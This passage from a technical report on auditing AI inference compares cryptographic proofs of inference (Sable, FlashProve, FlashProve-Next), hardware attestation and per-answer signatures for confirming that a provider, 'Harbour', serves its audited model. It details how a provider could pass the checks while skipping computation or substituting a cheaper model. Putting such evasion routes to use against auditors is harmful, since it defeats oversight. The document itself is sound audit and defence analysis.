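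The auditor also needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. If Harbour won't hand over the weights, protected hardware could run the check, as in the Attestable Audits prototype.

### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without repeating it or seeing the weights. The idea resembles a shortcut for checking whether C is the product of two large matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares Cr with A(Br). If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, and comparing them takes far less work than multiplying A by B.

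*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a committed model produced a whole reply from a given prompt, including the random choices and the point where it stopped. Inconsistent rounding would invalidate the proof, so Sable replaces the model's arithmetic with an exact integer version.

| Sable, 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 | |
|---|---|
| Time to prove 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 92.5 seconds |
| Time to prove 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
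| Proving time compared with computing the same tokens | 41 to 50 times |
| Cost of a proof for 4,096 tokens | 6.4 cents |
| Size of that proof | 134.8 MiB |
| Time to check it on one CPU core | 19 seconds |

This is quick progress. An earlier system that Karvonen and colleagues cite took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) proposed a lighter check based on sampling because they estimated that proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Sable is faster than that for prompts of this length. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, still had to extrapolate its timings to reach the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

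Harbour would have to serve the integer version, and the auditor would have to test that version. The integer version's most likely token matched the original model's at only 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 8.3% higher. A verifier also needs the full prompt, including any system prompt, so the auditor could check a proof, but customers couldn't unless Harbour published its system prompt. Sable suits only open models because its proofs leak a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights.

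According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and proves text from a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU. Each proof checks a single token by default, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that companies don't run integer versions, and proposes proofs about the ordinary floating-point computation instead. The prover commits to a record of the run, and the proof checks randomly chosen pieces of it. But at the default thresholds, a provider could skip nearly half of the computation, or replace nearly half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering both thresholds to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and requires about 6.6 times as much computation. In a lighter setting with 153 samples, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took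 450 seconds of GPU time. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, so it needs outside review before an auditor relies on it.

At Sable's speed, proving every answer would multiply Harbour's computing costs by more than 40. Proving a random 1% of answers would add between 41% and 50%, while re-running the same sample would add a fraction of a percent.

| Method | Flawed or hijacked code | Varying answers | Untested questions |
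|---|---|---|---|
| IMA with Keylime | Catches unapproved files that run | No help | No help |
| Event tracing | Catches unusual actions | No help | No help |
| Deterministic engine | No help | Removes variation on one type of GPU and software version | No help |
| Re-running a sample | Catches faults that change the sampled answers, unless the auditor's machine shares them | Tolerates small differences | Shows that the audited model wrote the answer |
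| Exact proof, as in Sable | Catches any departure from the committed model in a proven answer | Removes variation | Shows that the audited model wrote the answer |

Re-running and proofs would both miss hostile code that copies customers' questions but doesn't change the answers. They also can't show that an answer is correct or safe. Somebody has to read and score a sample of real answers to learn that about new questions.

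### A signature on every answer

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signed records from training data to each response. In the last link, the inference engine signs every response. The signature covers digests of the request and response, the model's name and version, the digest of the weights, the time, a one-time number and a sequence number. The signature and some of these values arrive in the response's HTTP headers. The customer's program fetches the provider's public key, checks the signature, and rejects responses more than about five minutes old.

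Such a signature would show that whoever holds Harbour's key vouched for this answer to this request. It would be useful evidence in a dispute, because it would reveal if a middleman had altered the answer, and Harbour couldn't later deny having sent it.

The signature on an answer wouldn't prove which model wrote it. Harbour fills in the digest of the weights, so it could run a cheaper model and sign the digest of the audited one. Sharif lists silent substitution among the threats, but the signature only makes the false claim traceable to Harbour. The signed record of a deployment has a field for a hardware report. The claim would be credible if the measured software created the signing key inside a confidential VM and filled in the digest itself. But Sharif's steps for verifying the full chain never check the hardware report, and the ordinary procedure makes checking the weights' digest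 optional.

The design also fits a service like Harbour poorly. The inference engine signs its own output, so if the output guard rewrites that output, the signature won't match what the customer reads. The engine receives a combined prompt from the orchestrator, and a customer can't compute its digest without the private system prompt. The signed fields don't include the temperature, the guards' settings or the system prompt as a separate item. Signed receipts from each service would fix some of these problems, but the draft doesn't define any.

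The first version of the draft expired on 2 October 2026. Its rules for keys would also need to change before a regulator could use the signatures. Under the current rules, Harbour would replace its signing keys at least monthly and could remove an old public key from its website after a recommended 30 days. A regulator who arrived a year later would have to ask Harbour for the key, unless the auditor had saved a copy.
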